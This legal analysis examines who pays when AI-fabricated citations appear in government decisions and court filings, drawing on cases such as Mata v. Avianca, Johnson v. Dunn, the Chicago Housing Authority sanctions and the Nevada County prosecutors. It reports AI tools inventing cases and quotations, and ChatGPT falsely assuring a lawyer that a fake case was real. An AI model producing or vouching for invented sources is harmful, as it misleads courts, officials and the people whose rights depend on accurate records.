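The injunction barred HHS from giving out money under the new rules but did not require it to fund the plaintiffs. The judge noted that HHS could invite applications again under the old rules. On September 2 the plaintiffs asked the court to make HHS hold the funds, and they filed their last written argument on that request on September 16, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. They were probably trying to get a ruling before the federal financial year ended on September 30, when many appropriations expire. Courts generally cannot redirect money that an agency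 has already legally committed to someone else.

*$86m in teen pregnancy prevention funds diverted to Trump-linked contractor* (Simmons-Duffin and Simon, 2026) reported on October 17 that $86 million meant for local grantees was going to one large contractor with ties to the administration. *Trump administration allegedly funnels $86 million from teen pregnancy prevention program* (Diamantakos, 2026) identified the contractor as Guidehouse, an AI services firm with no connection to reproductive health.

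Hennepin County's lawyers allege that HHS made the award illegally, out of public view and in unusual haste (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*). The statute provides for competitive contracts and grants, so the lack of an open competition could matter. If the award stands, the counties may have defeated the policy and still receive none of the money they were fighting over.

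### An Indian tax bill based on nonexistent judgments

India's tax department assesses many companies through a "faceless" system, in which the taxpayer does not know which official is handling the file. In 2025 it assessed KMG Wires, a Mumbai company, on income of about 279 million rupees ($3.1 million), although the company had declared about 31 million.

The official had cited three court judgments to justify one of the additions, and the company argued that none of them existed. The company also showed that the official had treated a supplier as if it had not answered the department's questions, when it had replied with invoices and other documents.

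The Bombay High Court quashed the assessment in October 2025, along with the demand for tax and the notice proposing a penalty. The judges appear to have assumed that AI had produced the judgments cited in the assessment. They warned officials who decide people's rights to check AI results before using them. The department could assess the company again, but had to give it a hearing and advance notice of any judgments the department meant to rely on.

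The fake sources mattered more here than in the American case, because the official had used them as the legal authority for part of the bill. There was also no dispute about which court could cancel the bill, and the company had not lost any funding that the judges would have had to restart. The remedy was nearly complete, except for the company's lost time and legal fees. Indian courts seldom make the government pay a successful taxpayer's full legal costs, so the company probably paid most of the cost of exposing the error. It also still had to argue about how much tax it owed.

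### Documents withdrawn without a court order

Governments can also correct a document themselves, which is much quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. In the best-known cases, they did so after journalists had checked the document.

In March 2025, the Norwegian city of Tromsø was considering a report that supported closing some of its schools. Journalists looked up the report's 18 sources and could not find 11 of them. The city admitted that staff had used AI and withdrew the report before any school closed because of it. This was a favorable case, because journalists found the error while the plan was still a proposal. Even so, families had spent weeks worrying about their schools, and the city had to restart the work at taxpayers' expense.

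South Africa's withdrawn AI policy was also still a draft when the news site News24 found that it cited nonexistent sources. The government had invited public comment, so anyone who had already prepared a response may have wasted the effort.

The US government corrected its *Make America Healthy Again* report but kept the findings. In May 2025 NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, found that seven of the cited studies did not exist, partly by asking their supposed authors. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author of a paper on adolescent anxiety that she had not written. The White House replaced the report with a corrected version the same day. In September 2025 the government published a strategy that built on the report.

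A critic would have had trouble getting a court to set that report aside, because it ordered nobody to do anything and so was probably not a final decision under the APA. The Information Quality Act of 2000 lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct what it publishes. But in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody an enforceable right to correct information, so an agency that refuses a request may face only embarrassment.

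Newsrooms paid for the checking in all three cases, and researchers spent time confirming that they had not written work attributed to them. Newspapers have a reason to check a national policy. Few would check the references in a letter refusing one family a benefit, so the family would have to find the error itself.

### Recovering legal fees from the government

American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even if they win. The Equal Access to Justice Act makes an exception for some people who beat the federal government in court, including in Administrative Procedure Act cases. The winner recovers reasonable fees unless the government shows that its position was "substantially justified". In *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988), the Supreme Court said this means justified enough to satisfy a reasonable person. The government's position includes the agency's original conduct as well as its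 arguments in court.

An agency would struggle to justify a decision that rested mainly on invented studies. It would have a better chance if they were a small part of an otherwise defensible case, because judges look at the government's position as a whole.

Only smaller parties qualify. An individual's net worth must be no more than $2 million. A business, organization or local government generally must have a net worth of no more than $7 million and no more than 500 employees, although charities are exempt from the net worth limit. Hennepin and King counties are too large because each employs thousands of people, but SIECUS may well qualify. Larger parties can recover fees if the government acted in bad faith, but carelessly trusting a chatbot probably does not count as bad faith.

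The Act also limits the hourly rate to $125, which courts usually raise to roughly $250 for inflation. If a clinic's lawyers spend 400 hours on a case at $500 an hour, the clinic is billed $200,000, recovers about $100,000 and pays the rest itself. In the teen pregnancy case, nonprofit groups have absorbed much of this cost. Public Citizen's *Hennepin County v. HHS* lists Public Citizen, Democracy Forward and the law firm Dunn Isaacson Rhee as lawyers for the two counties and SIECUS, while Planned Parenthood's national organization represents its affiliate. Clients who are represented for free can generally still recover fees.

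The larger difficulty is that the plaintiffs have not yet won in the sense the Act requires. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers obtained a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended licences over unpaid court fines. The state then repealed the law, which ended the case, and the Supreme Court held that the drivers had not "prevailed" and could not recover their fees. That case concerned a different fee statute, but courts usually interpret "prevailed" the same way in both. If HHS dropped its policy before a final judgment, SIECUS might recover nothing.

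The Court had already held in *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001) that a lawsuit that merely prompts the defendant to change course does not count as a win. An agency that withdraws a document full of fake sources soon after someone sues may therefore owe nothing to the person who exposed them. The rule rewards agencies for correcting errors quickly, but it also means that people who find the most obvious errors, which agencies have most reason to correct at once, are among the least likely to recover their legal costs.

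When an agency pays fees under the Act, the money comes out of its own budget, which is not the case for most damages judgments. An agency that had to pay the clinic $100,000 could try to recover it from the developer of its drafting tool, but under standard terms the developer would probably call it an indirect loss and refuse to pay.

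## Lawyers and other licensed professionals who sign the document

An agency that withdraws a faulty document soon after someone sues may owe its opponent nothing. But a judge can penalize lawyers for filing a fabricated citation even after they withdraw it.

### What a signature promises

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to sign most documents they file in US federal civil cases. By filing a document, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that the law supports its arguments and that evidence supports its factual claims.

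The test is objective, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a nonexistent case was real has still broken the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court called the signer's responsibility personal and "nondelegable." A lawyer who relied on a junior colleague or a chatbot therefore has the same responsibility as one who did all the research alone.

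The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to AI in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide from a legal data company, the court held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a document citing an invented case, so it generally does not matter whether a person or an AI tool invented it. The court suspended the lawyer from practising before it for six months and said the penalty was severe because of the lawyer's repeated lack of candour.

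The inquiry only has to be reasonable, which leaves room for honest mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of rulings on AI-invented material. It includes *Gharavi v. Google* (2026), in which a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that the legal research service Bloomberg Law had reported. According to Charlotin, the judge refused to impose sanctions because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

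Lawyers also answer to the bar authorities that license them. The professional rules require competence, forbid knowingly making a false statement to a court, and make senior lawyers supervise junior ones. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's benefits and risks or get help from someone who does, and they must carefully review its output before filing it. Managers must set clear policies on its use. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is only advisory, but courts have begun to cite it.

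Several courts have added rules on AI use. Since December 2024, the federal court in Nebraska has required a certificate with each brief, confirming either that nobody used generative AI or that a human signer checked all the generated text, according to a list kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in place since January 2025, permits AI and holds lawyers, judges and people without lawyers accountable for what they submit. Florida amended its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Most of these rules repeat duties that signers already had. A certificate probably helps most as a reminder on the day of filing, and it makes it harder for a lawyer who signed one to claim ignorance later.

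Other licensed professionals make similar promises. An American engineer or land surveyor may generally seal only work that they prepared or closely directed, a standard that licensing boards call "responsible charge." An engineer who seals an AI-generated drawing after a glance has broken that rule even if the design is safe. Auditors must gather enough reliable evidence to support their opinion and keep records that would let another experienced auditor see what they did. Regulators can therefore punish an engineer or auditor for poor checking even if no error has resulted, while judges usually learn that a lawyer skipped the check only when a fake case turns up. If a licensed surveyor had sealed the flood letter, the buyer could have complained to the licensing board, which could suspend the surveyor but generally could not award the buyer $300,000.

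### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database is the main record of AI errors in court. On October 10, 2026, it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The earlier totals in the table come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the web note *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

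| Date | Decisions in the database | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of May 2025 | 129 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | about 5 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | about 5 |

The total is still growing quickly, but the pace seems to have levelled off in 2026. The total partly depends on how fast Charlotin and his volunteers find and enter decisions, so it is only a rough guide to how often lawyers make these errors.

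The database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI system had invented. It misses fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored without comment, so it undercounts the errors.

Charlotin's database may also count some errors that people made as AI errors. A copy from January 2026 lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 44 of the 50 most recent entries. In most of these cases, the judge inferred AI use from the look of the citations. That inference is reasonable when a brief cites several cases that do not exist, but weaker when there is only a single garbled reference. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use and the court did not confirm it, and describes this as a judgment call.

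*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026, shows how hard it can be to establish where an error came from. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted checking too little but denied using generative AI to write that part. The court removed the citations and related arguments and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, but did not decide where the cases had come from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident, against the tracker's own published criteria.

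The lawyer's denial is also weak evidence. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* recounts that earlier in 2026 another Nebraska lawyer, Greg Lake, told the same court that AI had played no part in a brief with dozens of bad citations, then admitted days later that he had used it. The uncertainty makes almost no difference to the signer, who is responsible whether or not AI was used. It matters more to anyone using these counts to judge how often AI products fail.

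### Who files these documents

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University downloaded Charlotin's database in October 2025 and read the US orders that involved lawyers or paralegals. The sample had 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025, with 129 firms or government offices at fault.

Lawyers working alone made up half of the 129, and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 40 percent. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56 percent of the cases and defendants in 31 percent. Only 34 orders named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Westlaw's AI tools, which the company sells specifically for legal research, came next with six.

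The results do not show that small firms are more likely than large ones to make these errors, because many American lawyers work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn had to guess the size of some firms, and a large firm may be better at fixing a mistake before a judge writes about it. Still, lawyers who work alone have nobody else to check their citations. Only two of the 129 were government offices, but two of the eleven private firms with more than 25 lawyers, Butler Snow and Goldberg Segalla, made their errors while defending public bodies.

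### Penalties for private lawyers

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes.

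Judge Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and misleading the court. He ordered them and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to Mata and to the six judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He dismissed Mata's suit the same day because it was filed too late, so the fake cases probably did not change the outcome.

For the next two years, most fines were between $500 and $5,000. Then courts began to raise them. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over fake and misdescribed citations in appeals against a Tennessee city. It also ordered them to pay the city's legal fees for the appeals.

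The New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer $5,000 over fabricated citations in a murder appeal. The fine in *Mata* was the same, although that case was about a passenger's injured knee and a murder defendant has far more to lose. Judges set fines mainly by what the lawyer did and what might deter others, so the amount is a poor measure of the harm.

The largest US penalty in Charlotin's database, as of October 2026, comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. According to Vaquill's account of the orders, three of the plaintiffs' briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real sources. After the defendants objected, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed new briefs that removed the fabricated material but kept the legal claims it had supported. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up.

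Clarke calculated the fine from a schedule that the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had introduced days earlier, which set $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. The fine came to $15,500, with $7,500 for citations and $8,000 for quotations. He then added the defendants' legal fees of $94,704, for a total of about $110,200. Clarke reasoned that lawyers "weigh risks and rewards for a living" and might treat a known fine as a cost of doing business. This worry is realistic because if opponents notice only one fake case in five, a $500 fine costs the lawyer an average of $100 per fake case, less than the price of an hour's research at most firms.

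Brigandi owes about $96,000 of the total. Timothy Murphy owes the other $14,200. He was the local lawyer the court's rules required because Brigandi practised in California. Murphy had not written or signed the briefs, but he had broken a separate rule requiring local lawyers to take a meaningful part in the case. Brigandi told the court in July 2026 that he had never used AI. The judge thought the client, Joanne Couvrette, had probably used it to draft the briefs, since the defendants offered evidence of this and neither lawyer nor client contradicted it.

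Licensing authorities can also discipline the professional who signs. A Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, filed citations from ChatGPT without checking them and then blamed an intern. In 2023 the state's disciplinary judge approved suspending him for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days if he completed probation.

### Alabama's prison lawyers

Governments often hire private firms to defend them, and a false citation in one of those filings is an error in a document the public paid for. *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, concerns a prisoner, Frankie Johnson, who had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prisons. The law firm Butler Snow defended Dunn and filed two motions about gathering evidence in May 2025. Johnson's lawyers could not find five of the cases cited in them.

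William Cranford, a lawyer at Butler Snow, drafted the two motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, the senior partner whose name also appeared on both, did not read the first and skimmed the second. None of the three checked whether the cases existed, and each assumed that someone else would.

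Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about this problem in June 2023 and required written permission to use AI tools for research, but a partner who knew about the policy ignored it.

Judge Anna Manasco then had to find a rule that the lawyers had broken. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about gathering evidence, and the rules that do apply don't cover false statements of law. Alabama's professional rule on candour forbids only knowing falsehoods, and the lawyers had not known that the cases were fake. Manasco relied instead on a court's inherent power to protect its proceedings, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found that making no effort to check was reckless enough to qualify.

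Butler Snow asked for a lighter penalty because real cases supported the same legal points. Judge Manasco refused. She described that support as luck, and thought leniency would tempt lawyers who were already sure of their conclusions to let AI fill in the citations.

She also imposed no fine, because her survey of earlier cases had persuaded her that fines and embarrassment were not working. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their other pending cases. For a lawyer with a large practice, that could cost far more than $5,000.

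The firm itself avoided a penalty because it had taken reasonable precautions and responded seriously. It paid a second firm, whose 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fake citations. It also promised not to charge Alabama for anything connected with the false filings.

The order gave Johnson's lawyers no money for finding the fakes. Alabama lost its lawyers in the case and had 30 days to replace them, probably with lawyers from the attorney general's office, whose time the public also pays for. But the state did not drop the senior partner. The attorney general's representative told the judge that Lunsford remained the office's "counsel of choice." The state had paid Lunsford tens of millions of dollars to defend it in prison lawsuits, according to 1819 News, an Alabama news outlet. When a public body keeps hiring the same lawyer, that lawyer is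 under less commercial pressure to check the documents they sign.

### The Chicago Housing Authority's lawyers

In January 2025 a jury ordered the Chicago Housing Authority (CHA) to pay $24 million to the families of two children who suffered brain damage from lead paint in its apartments. CHA's lawyers at Goldberg Segalla asked the judge to overturn or reduce the award. Their motion relied on *Mack v. Anderson*, a supposed Illinois ruling that allowed defendants to blame other sources of lead. Whether CHA could do so had been the main dispute over evidence at the trial, and the judge had repeatedly ruled against CHA on it.

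The families' lawyers reported that the case did not exist. Danielle Malaty, a partner at the firm, had found it with ChatGPT. She had previously written about the risks of trusting AI without checking it. Larry Mason, the lead lawyer, had signed the motion after checking it for typos and factual mistakes.

At a hearing in July, almost two months after the families' lawyers had raised the problem, Mason told the judge three times that only one citation was wrong. The families' lawyers checked the rest and found 14 places where the motion misdescribed real cases. In one, it said a court had cut an excessive award when the court had expressly refused to. They also found false citations in two earlier motions. The firm blamed AI for only two of the errors, so nobody knows how many of the others came from ChatGPT rather than careless lawyers.

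In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), Judge Thomas Cushing of the Circuit Court of Cook County ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. He based the total on the 59.5 hours that a lawyer for the families had spent on the problem, at $1,000 an hour. Mason had argued that nobody could expect him to check more than 50 cases himself. Cushing answered that Mason should at least have read the newly discovered case that seemed to win his central argument.

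Malaty paid nothing in this case, because the Illinois rule applies to the person who signed, and she had not. She had already lost her job. In a different lawsuit, another judge had fined her $10 for the same mistake, and she had agreed to pay her opponents' fees. Illinois courts disagree on whether the rule reaches a lawyer's firm. Goldberg Segalla settled that question in this case by accepting responsibility and asking the judge to penalize it instead of its lawyers.

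Cushing also struck out two parts of CHA's motion, including the whole argument that the award was too high. He then rejected the request for a new trial. With legal fees and other costs, CHA owed nearly $32.2 million, according to the radio station Cities 92.9. Nobody can say whether the argument would have worked, but if an honest version had persuaded a judge to cut the $24 million award by 5 percent, CHA would have saved $1.2 million, about 20 times what its lawyers had to pay.

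### Who receives the money

Under Rule 11, a fine normally goes to the court. The opposing side can recover its legal fees only if it asks for sanctions and the judge decides that an award is needed to deter others. When a judge imposes sanctions without being asked, as Castel and Manasco did, the people who exposed the fake cases may receive nothing.

The defendants in *Couvrette* won $94,704 but may have trouble collecting it. By June 2026 Brigandi had not paid even the $15,500 fine, and the judge ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. A lawyer who practises alone may not have that much money.

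In the Chicago case, the money went to the families' law firm, which was working for a share of the award and so had earned nothing for those hours. The families got no compensation for the months of delay.

The lawyer's client can end up worst off. Rule 11 protects clients from fines over their lawyers' legal arguments, but judges can still strike those arguments or end the case. Clarke permanently dismissed the *Couvrette* plaintiffs' claims, although he also blamed the client. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck Jason Regan's brief, dismissed his appeal and referred his lawyer for possible discipline. In *State v. Smith*, the client lost the arguments attached to the fake citations, and the court upheld the murder conviction.

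Judges can avoid much of this harm. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers who had filed the fakes to pay the other side $8,044 for its wasted costs, and it preserved their client's appeal by allowing 28 days to file a new brief. This approach works well when the lawyer can pay and the client is innocent.

### Malpractice claims

A client who loses a case because of a lawyer's carelessness can sue the lawyer for malpractice. Carelessness should be easy to prove when the lawyer cited a case that does not exist, but it is much harder to prove that it caused a loss, because the client generally has to show that they would probably have won with competent work. Regan would have to persuade a second court that the divorce appeal should have succeeded.

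Most American courts treat a client's lost chance of winning a case as all or nothing. Suppose a client had a 40 percent chance of winning $500,000 before the lawyer ruined the case. The client recovers nothing from the lawyer, because winning was less likely than not, whereas a client with a 60 percent chance can recover the full amount. English courts can instead compensate for the lost chance, which would give the first client about $200,000.

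Many American states also bar convicted defendants from suing their defence lawyer until a court has overturned the conviction. A defendant whose murder appeal failed partly because the lawyer cited invented cases would usually have to get the conviction overturned some other way before suing.

CHA could sue Goldberg Segalla over the struck arguments, but it would have to prove that a judge would have reduced the award. The firm would reply that the same judge had already rejected many of its arguments. An opposing party such as Johnson generally cannot sue for malpractice, because the lawyer owed professional care to the client, not the opponent.

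Even when a claim succeeds, recovery depends on the lawyer's ability to pay. Malpractice insurance typically covers damages but not court fines, and very few states require lawyers to have it.

A lawyer who has to pay could try to pass the loss on to the AI developer, but would face the same difficulties as the county in the flood-letter example. The $240 liability cap on a $20-a-month personal ChatGPT account would not cover Oregon's penalty for citing one fake case.

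### Whether penalties make lawyers check

The argument for holding the signer responsible is that the signer can check the document quickly. Looking up more than 50 cases, as in the Chicago motion, might take one lawyer a day or so at ten minutes each. The families' lawyer spent 59.5 hours dealing with the consequences, not including the time spent by the judge and the other lawyers. Unlike the developer, the signer also knows what each case is supposed to prove.

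The same argument is weaker when a brief misdescribes a real case, because the signer has to read the case to notice. Specialist research tools only partly solve this problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal tools that draw on real databases gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer still has to read the case.

The evidence that penalties work is poor. Charlotin's total roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and October 2026, while fines reached six figures. Cushing and Manasco both cited the growing number of cases as proof that earlier sanctions had failed. Both firms they dealt with had written policies on AI, and lawyers at both had published warnings about it.

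But the total alone cannot show that penalties have no effect, because there might have been many more fake cases without them. Lawyers' use of AI has also grown, so the share of AI-drafted filings with fake cases may have fallen even as the number rose. The levelling-off in 2026 fits that explanation, but it could also mean that the database cannot keep up or that judges no longer write about each fake.

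Most penalties are milder than the widely reported ones. Of the 50 most recent entries in the January copy of Charlotin's database, 21 ended in a warning and only three listed a sum of money. A lawyer who knows only the news coverage might overestimate the risk.

Professional penalties don't apply to everyone who files these documents. Pfefferkorn found 160 US cases in the database involving people who represented themselves, compared with 114 involving lawyers. Self-represented litigants have no licence to lose and often no money for a fine, and many use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

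Courts could do some of the checking themselves. Software can already compare a brief's citations with a legal database, and Charlotin offers one such tool. If clerks checked every filing this way on arrival, they could return a brief that cites nonexistent cases before the other side spent time on it. They would still miss many real cases that the brief misdescribes, like most of those in the Chicago motion.

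## When prosecutors, police officers and judges sign the error

A client whose private lawyer cites invented cases can try to sue for malpractice, but someone who stays in jail because a prosecutor cited invented cases cannot. American law also protects prosecutors, judges and police officers personally from most lawsuits for damages, whatever protection their employer has.

### Why the signer rarely pays damages

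Prosecutors have absolute immunity when they act as advocates, so a lawsuit fails even if the prosecutor lied. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), a man who had won release after a murder conviction accused the prosecutor of knowingly using false testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim because prosecutors who feared lawsuits from the people they convicted might lose the independence their job requires. The justices admitted that this left some wronged defendants without compensation from the prosecutor, and pointed to criminal law and professional discipline as the remaining checks.

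A brief arguing against bail is plainly an advocate's work, but a sworn statement of facts may not be. In *Kalina v. Fletcher* (1997), a prosecutor in Washington State swore to facts in support of an arrest warrant, and some of them were wrong. The Court treated the prosecutor as a witness and allowed only the weaker protection that police officers have. A prosecutor therefore takes a greater personal risk by signing an AI-drafted affidavit than by signing an AI-drafted brief. Chief prosecutors have absolute immunity under *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009) against claims that they trained or supervised their trial staff badly.

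Judges have absolute immunity for judicial acts unless they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl, who believed she was having her appendix removed. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge. Immunity covers a judge who signs an order citing nonexistent cases much more clearly.

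Police officers usually have only qualified immunity, which they lose if they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. But carelessness rarely violates the Constitution. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a false statement in a warrant application matters only if the officer made it deliberately or recklessly and the warrant depended on it. An officer who reads an AI-drafted application and misses a wrong name is probably not liable, but signing it unread might be reckless. If the officer repeats the error as a trial witness, they have absolute immunity for the testimony under *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983).

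Even officers who lose civil rights cases seldom pay. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in such cases against officers in 81 jurisdictions.

The harmed person can still ask a court for a new hearing, and the signer can face a court penalty, professional discipline or dismissal. A long-running California case has tested most of these remedies and penalties.

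### The Nevada County prosecutors

In August 2025 Kyle Kjoller was in jail awaiting trial in Nevada County, in northern California. Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit legal group, filed a habeas petition for him, asking a court to rule on whether his detention was lawful. Madison Maxwell, a deputy district attorney, filed a response on September 4 urging the Court of Appeal to reject the petition.

The answer cited three cases that do not exist. The volume and page numbers led to real cases on other subjects, including whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. Maxwell had verified the brief under penalty of perjury. These details come from *Petitioner’s Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, by Kjoller's lawyers, Santina, White and colleagues. The lawyers represent one side, but they rely heavily on the office's own filings and emails.

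They also found flawed briefs in three other prosecutions:

| Case | What the prosecutors were opposing | Who first raised the errors | Days from filing until the office withdrew or fully corrected the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Excluding evidence from the trial | The judge | 20 |
| McGrath | Mental health treatment in place of prosecution | Defence lawyers | 145 |
| Kjoller | Release from jail | Defence lawyers | 176 |
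| Mosley | Mental health treatment in place of prosecution | Defence lawyers | 126 |

The first McGrath brief cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, and only one was both real and accurately cited throughout. In November the office filed amended briefs in McGrath and Mosley that kept some of the errors, which brought the total to six flawed briefs.

On August 28 the judge in the Turner case warned Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, about the dangers of AI-invented authorities. Stuart later told the Court of Appeal that the office had immediately told its staff not to rely on AI. Maxwell filed the Kjoller brief a week after the hearing.

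When Kjoller's lawyers asked for sanctions, Stuart and Maxwell phoned his trial lawyer and told him the cases were real lower-court decisions. Stuart asked him to withdraw the motion and suggested that filing it had been unethical. She has since described the conversation as "inquisitive." After the Court of Appeal denied the motion, Stuart sent an email listing rules the defence might have broken and cautioning that similar motions "may warrant closer scrutiny." A defence lawyer with less support might well have dropped the matter at that point.

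The Court of Appeal eventually agreed with Kjoller that the county had held him unlawfully and ordered a new bail hearing. The invented cases did not win the argument, but answering them took time in a case where the client was in jail.

His lawyers filed a second motion for sanctions and asked the California Supreme Court to step in. In January 2026 that court overturned the refusal to impose sanctions. It asked the Court of Appeal to consider a deeper investigation of the alleged misconduct and its effect on cases, according to Johnson (2026), *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*. The Court of Appeal then ordered the office to explain why it should not face a penalty.

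On February 27 the office conceded that its citations had "all the markings" of AI inventions. It asked not to be sanctioned, saying it had trained its staff, adopted an AI policy and checked 18 months of its own briefs, finding only minor problems. It traced the fabricated citations to two deputies over about four weeks. The defence replied that the office had given similar assurances the previous autumn, when flawed briefs were still before the courts, and that it had not disclosed how many briefs it checked or which ones had problems.

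Maxwell's explanations changed too. She had told Kjoller's lawyers that she mixed up citations because she had too many browser tabs open. In the McGrath case, she told the judge that she had typed a nonexistent case name herself. In a sworn declaration opposing sanctions in August 2026, Johnson reports, she said that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, and had refused to let her promptly report the mistakes and apologize. She also said that junior lawyers worked with little oversight after senior staff left, and that she had brain fog, which she blamed on high blood sugar.

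Maxwell, who no longer works at the office, has an obvious interest in blaming her supervisors, and her account conflicts with Stuart's. The office did not immediately respond to Johnson's request for comment. Even if Maxwell is right, *Van de Kamp* would probably protect the supervisors from a damages claim by Kjoller, so they may face consequences for their role only in the sanctions case.

The defence asked the court to make the prosecutors' office compensate it for its work on the fake citations, but put off arguing about the kind and size of the penalty until the facts were established. Johnson reported in August that the Court of Appeal had appointed a judge to investigate. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* reports only that the court had announced it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence and make findings on sanctions.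 A year after the first flawed brief, nobody had yet paid anything. The cost of the investigation had fallen on a nonprofit and a public defender's office that, by the defence's account, has less than half the prosecutors' resources.

### The Justice Department's discipline of its own lawyers

Federal prosecutors' offices also defend the government in civil cases. Derence Fivehouse sued the US Defense Department over a change to its health program's medication coverage. In December 2025 Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney in North Carolina, filed a response that attributed invented quotations to real appeals court decisions. After Fivehouse noticed, Renfer told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft and that the error was "clerical in nature," without mentioning AI.

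Renfer did not admit using AI until a hearing in March 2026, after Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers had begun going through the false passages one by one. Renfer testified that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The judge did not believe him, partly because Renfer had filed the response a week before the deadline. The next day, the Justice Department fired Renfer, who had worked in the office for 17 years.

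In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2026), Judge Numbers publicly reprimanded Renfer in May but did not fine him. He reasoned that losing the job had cost Renfer far more than the usual fines, which ran from $1,000 to $6,000 in the cases the order listed. Numbers had earlier told the leaders of the U.S. attorney's office to explain why the whole office should not be jointly responsible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026). By the time of the hearing, the U.S. attorney had ordered all the office's lawyers to take two courses on professional conduct, and the final order penalized only Renfer. Fivehouse received nothing for the time he spent exposing the errors.

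Candour seems to have mattered a great deal. Judge Numbers contrasted Renfer with a federal public defender in the same district who had, on her own initiative, reported AI-invented cases in a sentencing document. The judge in that case simply let her file a corrected version.

In November 2026 the department's internal ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), published anonymous summaries of two findings against the department's lawyers. Bloomberg Law reported that one lawyer had used AI to draft a filing with invented quotations and then misled the court, and that OPR judged the violations to be knowing and intentional. Bloomberg Law noted that the facts match Renfer's case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026). The other lawyer had uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of a protective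 order, which OPR called reckless. That finding concerns confidentiality, so only the first involves a false document.

OPR sent both cases to a separate review unit, which can recommend that state bar authorities act, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Neither lawyer had lost their licence at that point.

*Imbler* relies on discipline to make up for immunity, but discipline has a poor record. *Preventable Error* (2010), by the Northern California Innocence Project, identified 707 cases from 1997 to 2009 in which California courts had found misconduct by prosecutors. The project found only six prosecutors whom the state bar had publicly disciplined during that period for their handling of a criminal case. Much of the misconduct in the 707 cases was probably minor, but fabricated citations might well be treated as minor too.

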